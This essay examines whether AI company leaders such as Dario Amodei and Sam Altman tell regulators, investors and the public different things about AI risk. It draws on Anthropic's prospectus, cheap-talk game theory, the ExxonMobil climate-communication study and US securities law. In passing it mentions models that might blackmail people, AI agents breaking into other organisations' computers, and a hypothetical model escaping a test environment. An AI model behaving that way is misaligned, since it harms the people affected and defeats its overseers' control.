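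On jobs, shareholders heard a milder version of Amodei's forecast. Anthropic wrote that AI might bring economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", and mentioned a $200 million commitment to study the changes with governments. Amodei had told the public to prepare for unemployment of 10% to 20%. The phrase "greater in magnitude" would not lead a reader to expect unemployment that high. No previous technology is an obvious precedent for it, except perhaps a few that ruined particular trades.

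### Who can slow the company down?

Shareholders who took the warnings seriously could do little about them. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote on ordinary matters. The founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries a fixed 50.1%. This arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three.

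A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. In principle, it could replace directors who cared too little about safety. But Mowshowitz calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

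Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects them equally from shareholders who want faster growth and from those who read 93 pages of risks and want the company to stop.

The structure may also have made it easier for Amodei to warn shareholders that he might put safety ahead of their returns. He had less reason to fear being fired than an executive whom shareholders can remove, so his main concern was whether they would still buy shares.

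### Were the warnings a sales pitch?

On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, with an option for the banks to buy up to 123.75 million more. All of these shares would have cost about $74 billion at the top of that range. Nine days later the company raised $81.3 billion from investors, so it must have increased the price, the number of shares or both.

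This is compatible with Marcus's view that the talk of danger was "pre-IPO marketing". AP came close to agreeing, reporting that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, was in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Deeter praised Anthropic's "unique set of disclosures", although investors don't usually welcome news that their money is at risk.

But revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, which explains the demand at least as well. Other observers thought the warnings gave investors a reason to hesitate. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate issue was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. He thought small investors had "every reason to question that path". David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a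 race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

The specific disclosures are poor advertising, since few companies would try to attract buyers by saying that their products might blackmail people, that their tests might not work and that they might be unable to get insurance. The broad statement about humanity is better suited to marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful without pointing to any particular defect. The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, whereas management can be held liable for what a prospectus contains. That liability is a reason to believe the warnings, but it also gives a company a reason to include them whether or not its leaders are worried.

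### OpenAI's unpublished draft

OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, and Semafor named the law firms Cooley and Wachtell as its advisers. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds, and the company held back a new model that had performed badly in safety evaluations. OpenAI's draft filing is not public, so it is unclear whether its risk factors are as stark as Anthropic's or limited to matters like chip prices and lawsuits.

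If safety was the real reason Altman postponed the listing, he made a sacrifice that a warning in a prospectus would not have required. The delay also meant he didn't have to tell public shareholders, in a legal document, how dangerous he thinks AI is. If OpenAI does list, its lawyers will have to word the worst case, which Altman described to venture capitalists in 2023 as "lights out for all of us".

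## Why would a leader say different things to different audiences?

Amodei says he concentrates on AI's risks because people can still change them, whereas the market will deliver many of the benefits whatever he says. Altman has said more about why his rivals frighten people than about why he now does it less. Neither man attributes his own choices to self-interest. In economists' simple model of a self-interested speaker with two audiences, a leader who would mislead legislators and investors separately may do better by being honest when he addresses them together. This no longer holds if he can be vague without consequence, or if warnings help sell his product.

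### Amodei's two essays

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that people sometimes took him for a "doomer" because he talked so much about risks. He gave four reasons for talking about them so much.

Dario Amodei's first reason for talking more about AI's risks than its benefits was that he could make more difference that way. He thought market forces were already driving AI's development and many of its benefits, while people's actions could greatly change how likely the risks were. He also thought AI companies sounded like propagandists when they listed the benefits, and he disliked leaders who talked like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thought a science-fiction tone made listeners take claims about AI's future less seriously.

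Leverage is a good reason for Amodei to talk mostly about AI's risks, since warnings may help prevent harm. So nobody can work out what he believes by counting his warnings. He could warn often and still expect AI to go well.

But leverage doesn't explain why he gave a starker warning on a venture capitalist's podcast in 2023 than he gave the Senate, since senators can do more about the risks. His dislike of sounding like science fiction explains this better.

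The 2024 essay describes what might happen "if everything goes right". Amodei imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. He also listed what would slow it down, such as the pace at which cells grow, missing data and the laws on clinical trials. His claim of abundance therefore came with conditions, but he mostly put off discussing the largest one, that people keep control of the AI.

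On 26 January 2026, the week after the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated the definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay almost word for word, so both essays are about the same technology. The first describes a civilisation that has survived the arrival of such AI, and the second describes the dangers of getting that far. He asked readers to imagine a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, are about to appear somewhere in the world. They might be hostile, work for terrorists, or help a dictator or a company to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too fast for it to stay stable.

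Amodei wanted his frightening essay to "jolt people awake". He thought that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices were the loudest, and that politicians had since become enthusiastic about AI even though the danger was closer. He had published his hopeful essay towards the end of the anxious period, and he published the frightening one when optimism was in fashion. This timing suggests that he wasn't telling people what they wanted to hear, though contradicting the public mood can also attract attention.

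He was careful not to sound like the people he calls doomers. He denied that disaster was inevitable or that theory alone showed it was probable, and he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively. He wanted the lightest rules that would work until there was evidence for stronger ones. Axios reported that his optimism also depended on governments and AI leaders being more candid with the public. On that view, candour is a safety measure, so an omission by an AI executive is worse than the same omission in most industries.

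Amodei's essay impressed readers who knew his work but didn't surprise them. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. He guessed that Amodei wrote it for people who knew the basics, hadn't thought much about them, and would listen because of who was speaking. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz remarked that Amodei had delivered his warning from a podium "built out of venture capital". The same is true of almost any warning from the head of an AI company, and it is a reason to check the warning rather than dismiss it.

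Amodei published both essays on his website, where senators and shareholders can read about cures in one and bioweapons in the other. He divided his message by subject, so readers need both essays to get all of it.

In August 2026 he returned to his worry about propaganda, writing on X that most people find it deceptive when the industry says AI will cure cancer, and that actually curing cancer would work better, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. Two months later, Anthropic told shareholders in its prospectus that AI could help cure diseases such as cancer.

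### Altman's explanations

Altman doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of his own choices. In the New Yorker's April 2026 profile, he said so many safety researchers had left OpenAI because his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI-safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. That may be why he sounds less like those researchers than he did in 2015, but it doesn't show whether he still shares their fear.

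After the attack on his house that month, Altman wrote about "the power of words and narratives", as NonZero Newsletter reported, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a Platformer column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found this unconvincing from a man who had spent a decade warning about AI. A year earlier, Altman had compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project.

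Fear of violence is a good reason for leaders to use milder language. It could even justify telling the public less than they tell regulators, but Altman didn't do that. He asked everyone to calm down, and in the same post he said their anxiety was justified.

He gave a fuller explanation in August on David Senra's podcast. He said he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the economy quickly, but it hadn't because people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said. This explains why his forecasts about jobs became milder, but it explains much less about his statements on extinction, since that risk doesn't depend on how quickly businesses adopt new software.

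Altman also named two dangers that he thinks are in tension: that people lose control of AI, and that one company, model or person gains too much power through it. Someone worried mainly about losing control will want a few careful developers under strict rules, while someone worried mainly about concentrated power will want AI in as many hands as possible. A leader who comes to worry more about concentrated power could therefore stop sounding like a safety researcher without having become less worried about AI.

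Altman mocked people who offer the public a cure for cancer and cheap goods in return for letting them make all the decisions. He said some of these people are just frightened, but their reasoning becomes a way to "justify a lot of power seeking behavior". He named nobody, though The Next Web noted that other outlets took him to mean Amodei. It also noted that Altman had suggested on his own blog in 2025 that enough computing power might let AI cure cancer.

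This theory about other people's motives comes from someone who competes with them. It also closely resembles what Emily Bender said in 2023 about executives including Altman.

### A model with two audiences

In economics, cheap talk is a message that is free to send and that nobody can verify, so its credibility depends on the sender's incentives. Most statements about whether AI will end the world are cheap talk. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines what happens when a speaker has two listeners who would react differently to the truth.

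Suppose a leader knows whether the danger from AI is high or low, but regulators and investors don't. Each group decides what to do after hearing him. The illustrative figures below show what he gains or loses if an audience believes the truth instead of a lie.

| Audience | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators alone | +3 | −1 |
| Investors alone | −2 | +2 |
| Both at once | +1 | +1 |

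A leader who talks only to regulators will call the danger high even when it is low, perhaps because strict rules would burden his rivals. The regulators can work this out, so they learn nothing from his warnings, including the true ones. A leader who talks only to investors will call the danger low even when it is high, so they learn nothing from his reassurance either.

Now suppose both groups hear him at the same time. When the danger is high, honesty gains him 3 with the regulators and loses him 2 with the investors. When it is low, honesty loses him 1 with the regulators and gains him 2 with the investors. Honesty leaves him 1 better off either way, so he tells the truth, and both audiences can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a politician who always wants votes, and so can't convincingly claim in private to side with liberals or conservatives.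 He may be believable when both are listening.

This leader fits the older suspicion of someone who alarms lawmakers and reassures investors. Judging by the model, the remedy is to have him address both groups together. A leader who expects each group to hear what he tells the other will tell both the same thing. Earlier, that seemed to be a reason to distrust his consistency, but with these numbers, what he tells them is true.

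With different numbers, speaking in public makes the leader less honest. Suppose he gains 3 by telling regulators the truth when the danger is high and 1 when it is low, so he would be honest with them in private. If investors also hear that the danger is high, he loses 4 with them. Admitting a high danger in public would therefore leave him 1 worse off, so he denies it to everybody. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to summit meetings that would turn into posturing if heads of state had to negotiate in public. The private briefings that Amodei offered senators in 2023 could likewise have been more or less honest than his testimony, depending on incentives that outsiders can only guess at.

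The investors' row changes if the newer suspicion is right and danger impresses investors because it implies power. The leader then gains 2 by telling them about a high danger and loses 2 by admitting to a low one. He would lose 3 in total by admitting a low danger in public, so he would warn everyone whatever the truth was, and nobody could learn anything about the danger from his warnings. Whether the public should believe a warning therefore depends a good deal on whether warnings help sell shares.

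### Why vagueness can pay

A leader may also prefer to say nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who wants to keep two employees and knows which one will get a promotion. If he tells them, the loser leaves, but if he reveals nothing, both may stay in the hope of being promoted.

The same can happen with regulators and investors, because they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose both groups are rational and think there is a 20% chance that the danger is high. Regulators who consider missing a real danger nine times worse than raising a false alarm will act, because the chance is above their threshold of 10%. Investors who consider both mistakes equally bad will keep buying, because the chance is below their threshold of 50%.

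In the table, the leader then gets 3 when the danger is high and 2 when it is low, compared with 1 in each case for telling everyone the truth. He does best by saying nothing, or by saying something that changes no one's opinion. Altman's statement to the Senate that AI could cause "significant harm to the world" is vague enough to have that effect. He may not have chosen the phrase for that purpose, and his "lights out" answer to venture capitalists four months earlier was blunt. Still, the example shows why asking a leader for odds or dates is more useful than asking him to name his worst fear.

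A speaker has less reason to be vague when both audiences would otherwise act on the same assumption. In that case, Farrell and Gibbons expect him to be honest if honesty is possible, because he can point out that he would have no reason to make his claim if it were false.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the leader knows how dangerous AI is, which no real leader does. It also has only two levels of danger. When McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed the speaker to be one of three types, she found cases where the speaker could convey information in private but could say nothing credible in public. So requiring leaders to always speak in public could sometimes leave everyone knowing less.

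Each listener in the model also cares only about her own decision and the truth. But real investors care a great deal about what regulators do, since a strict law can reduce the value of their shares. So a leader who frightens a Senate committee may lose investment, even from people who don't believe the warning.

Leaks and recordings can make private statements public. In the table, lying to investors in private about a high danger gains the leader 2, but he loses 3 if regulators hear the lie and believe it. He should therefore be honest if he thinks the chance of a leak is above two-thirds. Lying to regulators about a low danger gains him 1, but he loses 2 if investors hear it, so he should be honest if he thinks the chance of a leak is above one-half. TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch deck, and Reuters saw its draft prospectus, so AI executives have reason to think the chance of a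 leak is fairly high, at least for documents.

A recording also lets people compare what a speaker said with what they say later. Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left reputation out of their model. An executive who might have to explain an old video to a senator, or who could face a lawsuit over a prospectus, risks consequences for what they say. The model applies best to podcasts, conference talks and private dinners, and less well to the most formal documents.

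There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*) found that speakers conveyed more information in games where honesty was a stable strategy than in games where only empty talk was stable. Adding another audience also changed what speakers communicated. Executives might follow their incentives more closely than laboratory subjects do, because they have lawyers and press officers.

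### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Altman himself called this "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to building a bomb and then offering chosen customers a bomb shelter for $100 million, though he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Platformer read the same announcement as evidence that AI executives had been honest about the risks.

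Outsiders can check whether a software vulnerability exists, so the claim about Mythos was at least partly verifiable. A company that advertises a dangerous product and has one isn't deceiving its customers, however well the advertisement works. The charge of deception is stronger against warnings about future systems, which nobody can test.

Anthropic also makes a gentler pitch that presents safety as reliability. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, he can appeal to both banks and safety researchers with the same message.

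A bank and a researcher worried about loss of control both want a model that follows instructions. The bank also wants one that doesn't invent figures. The researcher wants the model to behave even when it is much smarter than the people checking it, which no bank can yet test before buying. Some safety work also protects people who aren't customers. Making a model refuse to help with a biological weapon does little for a bank, and checking that it refuses costs money. A customer who takes "safe" to mean "reliable" may therefore be right about the product but unaware of the dangers that worry the company.

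OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, apparently saw Anthropic's warnings as part of its sales pitch. According to Platformer, she told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic's story was built on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, and that OpenAI's positive message would win. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called her description of Anthropic a caricature. Anthropic's annualised revenue was by then $30 billion, against the $25 billion that OpenAI had last reported. The warnings may not explain the difference, since the companies count revenue differently and customers may just have preferred Claude.

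Another version of the theory is that executives warn of danger to get rules that will stop smaller rivals. This doesn't fit OpenAI's record well. OpenAI fought SB 1047 in California, lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act and, as Platformer noted, backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. A company hoping to use regulation against its rivals would presumably oppose less of it. The theory fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic has supported more rules, but the simpler explanation that Anthropic is worried about the danger also fits its record.

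### The tobacco comparison

AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, has published a broader version of the charge. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes today's problems look small and suggests that only the companies can handle what is coming. Even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down the risk of catastrophe.

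Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and talking about discrimination and deepfakes. Musk then signed an open letter asking for a pause, and the statement on extinction followed in May. In September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of that statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in America. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story about extinction worked.

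This shows that the warnings reached von der Leyen, and perhaps that they were useful to the industry, but it is weaker evidence about why anyone gave them. OpenAI's lobbying is a problem for his account, because the white paper in which the company asked Brussels for lighter rules in September 2022 didn't mention catastrophic risk. He could answer that the strategy began only the following spring. Testing that would require knowing whether the companies, in their private requests in 2023, cited existential risk as a reason to weaken the duties on existing products.

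Most of the technology industry's richest companies have played down the risk of extinction, which is also a good general reason to doubt that talking about it serves the industry. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that such fears were overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI showing up. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, so he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train AI, has quarrelled publicly with Amodei, and Fortune (2025) contrasted Huang's optimism with Amodei's gloom.

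The objection is convincing against the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but less so against a narrower suspicion about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon had large businesses to protect from frightened regulators, while a young company with little besides an AI model had more to gain from making the model sound momentous.

The founders' early warnings are harder to explain as marketing. Altman published his line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Platformer recalled that Musk said in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Neither had an AI model to sell at the time. That rules out the theory that Altman invented the danger to promote ChatGPT, but he may still have adopted other people's fear to recruit them.

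### Does it matter if the warnings distract people?

Some critics care less about motive than effect. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of existential risk as a diversion, and questions the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out what they call the Distraction Argument in steps. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce such risks.)

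The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Together, the premises imply that such talk does distract people from present harm, so a critic has to dispute at least one premise.

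Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its level in 2022. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both at the same time. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. In response to the claim that executives dominate the debate, they point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the statement on extinction.

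They are right that the argument needs evidence of cause, and that its supporters have mostly offered coincidence. But asking what caused an investment boom sets a high standard, because a legislator can be distracted without any change in the investment figures. Von der Leyen's speech is at least an example of the shift in attention that critics have in mind.

The argument also can't show whether executives such as Amodei believe what they say. A sincere warning about 2030 may take up time a committee would have spent on discrimination in 2026, and a cynical one may be ignored.

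### Evidence of sincerity

Sincere and strategic motives often lead to the same words. A leader who believes AI is dangerous, and notices that saying so impresses customers, will say it with a clear conscience. Observers can tell the motives apart only in situations where a worried person would act differently from a salesman.

*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) studies how speakers can make more of their claims believable by giving something up when they make them. The sacrifice helps only if someone who was bluffing wouldn't find it worthwhile. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a new model may not have been such a sacrifice, because the model had done badly in safety tests and releasing it might have hurt the company more than shelving it. A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it held back a model that customers wanted and the law allowed, while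 a competitor took the business.

Timing can also help distinguish sincere warnings from strategic ones, since sincere warnings should follow evidence of danger and strategic ones the company's needs. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of intelligence didn't mention extinction. OpenAI was becoming a large business by then, which fits the strategic explanation, but he may also have found GPT-4 reassuring. The louder warnings of 2026 are just as hard to interpret, because they came both as two companies prepared to sell shares and as AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

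When the timing of a warning doesn't show why a leader gave it, the content can help. Someone selling AI wants the product to seem powerful and the company to seem trustworthy, so they have little reason to volunteer that the company might be part of the danger. In his 2026 essay, Amodei included a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use AI to seize power. He presumably didn't mean Anthropic, but a reader could apply the phrase to it.

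Private messages would be the best evidence of what a leader believes, provided the recipient had nothing the leader wanted. Altman's 2015 messages to Musk don't meet that condition, because Musk was rich, already afraid of AI, and about to help fund OpenAI.

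## How can deception be told from ordinary emphasis?

Researchers can test for deception by comparing what a company told different audiences about the same question. Two researchers at Harvard did this for ExxonMobil and climate change, and a similar study could cover AI leaders. Such a comparison can't settle whether a speaker owed an audience a fuller answer, which is a question for ethics and law. By these standards, Altman probably misled some senators in 2023 without breaking the law, and Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essay on pacing differ mainly in emphasis. Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's founders deceived early recruits.

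### The ExxonMobil study

After journalists published internal documents about Exxon's early climate research, ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking and told them, "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) gathered 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They sorted the documents by how easily the public could see them, from internal memos to 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) in The New York Times.

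The two researchers checked each document for its position on whether climate change is real and caused by humans. They marked the relevant passages, then labelled the whole document as acceptance, doubt, both or no position. One researcher labelled every document. As a check, both independently labelled 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on 89% of the overall labels.

Because doubt about climate change was once reasonable, the paper excused doubt that the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that humans were responsible in documents from 1995 or earlier. The UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in 1990 and 1995.

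| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Share of those that accepted human-caused climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could hurt the economy.

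The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% plainly accepted human-caused climate change, and 61% both accepted and doubted it. All but two of the internal documents also predate the panel's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. Comparing the two groups therefore has the same weakness as comparing what an AI executive said in 2023 with what he said in 2026. The papers are better evidence, because the company's scientists were accepting climate change in journals in the same years that its advertisements cast doubt on it.

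Supran and Oreskes gave two further reasons for concluding that ExxonMobil had misled the public. First, its advertorials had millions of readers, while its typical peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations. The company could truthfully say it had published its research, but hardly anyone outside the field would have read it. Second, some advertorials were factually wrong. One from 2000 used temperature data from the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, to cast doubt on global warming. The scientist who had produced the data called this "very misleading".

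### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and its authors activists. The company said its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science, and that the authors had admitted their earlier allegations of hidden research were wrong. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) replied that they had never made those allegations.

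Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports more serious criticisms from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor whom ExxonMobil hired to review the study. She wrote that the people who label documents should ideally not know what a study is trying to find out. The authors had done the labelling themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they didn't merge until 1999, and argued that this kind of analysis can't show how a statement affected the public.

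Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for the review and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. They answered the objection about the merger by citing a 1983 report in which Mobil discussed the danger of global warming, long before it ran its advertisements. For an addendum, they also searched a newspaper archive and examined 1,448 advertisements. Of those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, somewhat less than the original 81%.

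They didn't answer the complaint about who did the labelling, and Neuendorf could be right about it regardless of who paid her. Still, the authors published quotations to support every label, so a sceptic can check them. A gap between 83% and 12% is probably too large for bias in the labelling to explain.

Neuendorf's point about effects is correct but limited. The study shows what ExxonMobil told newspaper readers, but a survey would be needed to show what those readers came to believe. The evidence of what the company knew is clearer. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that 63–83% of Exxon's own global warming projections had proved accurate, depending on the measure.

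### How to study AI leaders the same way

Published comparisons of AI leaders' statements often rely on hand-picked quotations, as when Marantz contrasted Altman's old and new blog posts. A study modelled on the ExxonMobil one would instead start from a list of occasions, such as every congressional hearing, investor event, customer conference and long interview at which a few named leaders spoke between 2023 and 2026, even those where nobody said anything memorable. Otherwise, the sample would contain too many frightening remarks, because journalists are more likely to quote "lights out for all of us" than a promise of better customer support.

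The researchers would also need a single claim, for instance that advanced AI could kill most people or permanently escape human control. "AI is dangerous" would be too vague, since a leader could agree with it by mentioning deepfakes. The researchers could then record whether a speaker gave odds or a date, accepted the claim without either, doubted it or didn't mention it.

The ExxonMobil method doesn't handle silence well. Its percentages leave out documents that took no position, which worked because Mobil was paying to express doubt. When AI leaders talk to customers, they seldom deny the danger, but they often don't mention it. Suppose a leader accepts the proposition at all four Senate hearings he attends. He also speaks at 40 product launches, and accepts it at the only one where the subject comes up. He would score 100% with both audiences, and the study would miss the silence that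 critics complain about. If the researchers instead counted every silence against him, he would score 2.5% with customers, even though launch speeches are normally about the product.

Recording the question a leader was asked helps distinguish deception from ordinary emphasis. Leaving out the worst case should count as evidence of deception if someone asked for it, but probably not if nobody asked and the subject was the price of a model.

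The researchers would also have to control for the date. Suppose a leader mentioned extinction in 60% of his talks to each audience in 2023 and 20% in 2026. In 2023 he gave 20 talks to legislators and five to investors, and in 2026 he gave five to legislators and 20 to investors. Over both years, he would have mentioned extinction in 13 of 25 talks to legislators and 7 of 25 to investors. He would seem to warn legislators almost twice as often as investors, though the audience made no difference.

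To meet Neuendorf's objection, people who don't know the study's purpose should label the transcripts. An editor should first remove names, dates and any clues to the audience, such as the word "Senator". Disagreements between the labellers would help show which statements were ambiguous. If half of them thought that "significant harm to the world" included extinction and half didn't, the senators who heard Altman say it probably couldn't tell whether he meant extinction.

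Even a careful study of AI leaders would have weaker evidence than Supran and Oreskes had. The UN's climate panel gave them an outside standard for when doubt had become unreasonable, but no comparable body has established the odds of an AI catastrophe. Researchers could only compare a leader's statements with each other. They would also have few internal documents, apart from those that leaks and lawsuits have made public.

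### Lying and misleading

To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. People can also mislead by saying only true things. Suppose a reporter asks an AI executive whether any of her company's models has ever broken out of a test environment. She says, "No model we've released has done that," although she knows that an unreleased one did it this morning. She hasn't lied, but she has deliberately given the reporter a false belief.

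The philosopher Jennifer Saul, who wrote a book on this distinction, argues that misleading someone is usually no better than lying to them. Either way, the executive intends the reporter to believe something false, and the reporter does. The common reply is that the reporter drew the false conclusion himself and could have asked about unreleased models. That defence is fair when the listener has time and knows what to ask, but senators get a few minutes each and often know much less about the subject than the witness.

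If Saul is right, showing that AI leaders didn't lie does little to clear them of wrongdoing. Most of the disputed statements are literally true or too vague to be false. It is more useful to ask whether a leader could see that listeners were forming a false belief and either intended this or let it happen.

### Does silence at a product launch imply safety?

Another philosopher, Paul Grice, explained that listeners infer things a speaker never says because they assume he is giving them as much information as the occasion calls for. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. He mentions only that the student's English is excellent and that he comes to class regularly. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the professor would know if he were good at it and would have said so.

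Grice allowed for speakers who openly decline to say more, as Amodei did when he told senators that publishing details about biological weapons could help an attacker. A speaker may also be vague because he doesn't know more. That excuses some vagueness about the odds of catastrophe, but not from a speaker who has already given someone else a number.

By Grice's rule, a product launch that never mentions extinction doesn't normally imply that AI is safe, because software developers come to learn what a model can do and what it costs. Similarly, when a carmaker presents a new engine without mentioning climate change, people don't conclude that the engine has no emissions.

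The answer changes if the speaker brings up danger himself. An executive who says he wants to be open about the risks, and then lists only wrong answers and biased hiring, implies that he has nothing much worse in mind. He implies the same if he gives that list when a customer asks what could go wrong.

Altman came a little closer to this at OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023, when he said that gradual release was the best way to deal with safety. A developer could have inferred that gradual release can handle AI's dangers. But Altman didn't list any dangers, and a sentence about release policy isn't enough to count as a promise of safety.

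### Testimony and share sales

American law on sworn testimony treats lying and misleading very differently. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had once had one, which was true, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't perjury, because it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston hadn't answered the question and to ask again. A witness who lies to Congress under oath can go to prison, but one who misleads by truthfully answering a slightly different question probably won't.

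The law on selling shares is stricter. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a type with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%, and an investor sued.

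The court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents nothing has made a pure omission. If he tells them he had dessert, he has told a half-truth. The court ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against securities fraud, lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure omissions. It didn't decide whether Macquarie had told any half-truths, or how to recognise one.

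A company selling shares to the public can also be liable under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, omits an important fact that the law requires there. Investors can't sue an AI company's chief executive under Rule 10b-5(b) just for not mentioning catastrophe on a podcast, but they may be able to sue if the company leaves a required fact out of its prospectus, even if nothing else in it is misleading.

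These categories are close to the ones Grice's rule suggests. The professor's reference is a half-truth, and a product launch that doesn't mention danger is usually a pure omission. The law is more lenient than Grice in one respect, because on his account listeners can draw conclusions from complete silence when the occasion called for an answer. But the court made a similar allowance when it defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning.

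### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

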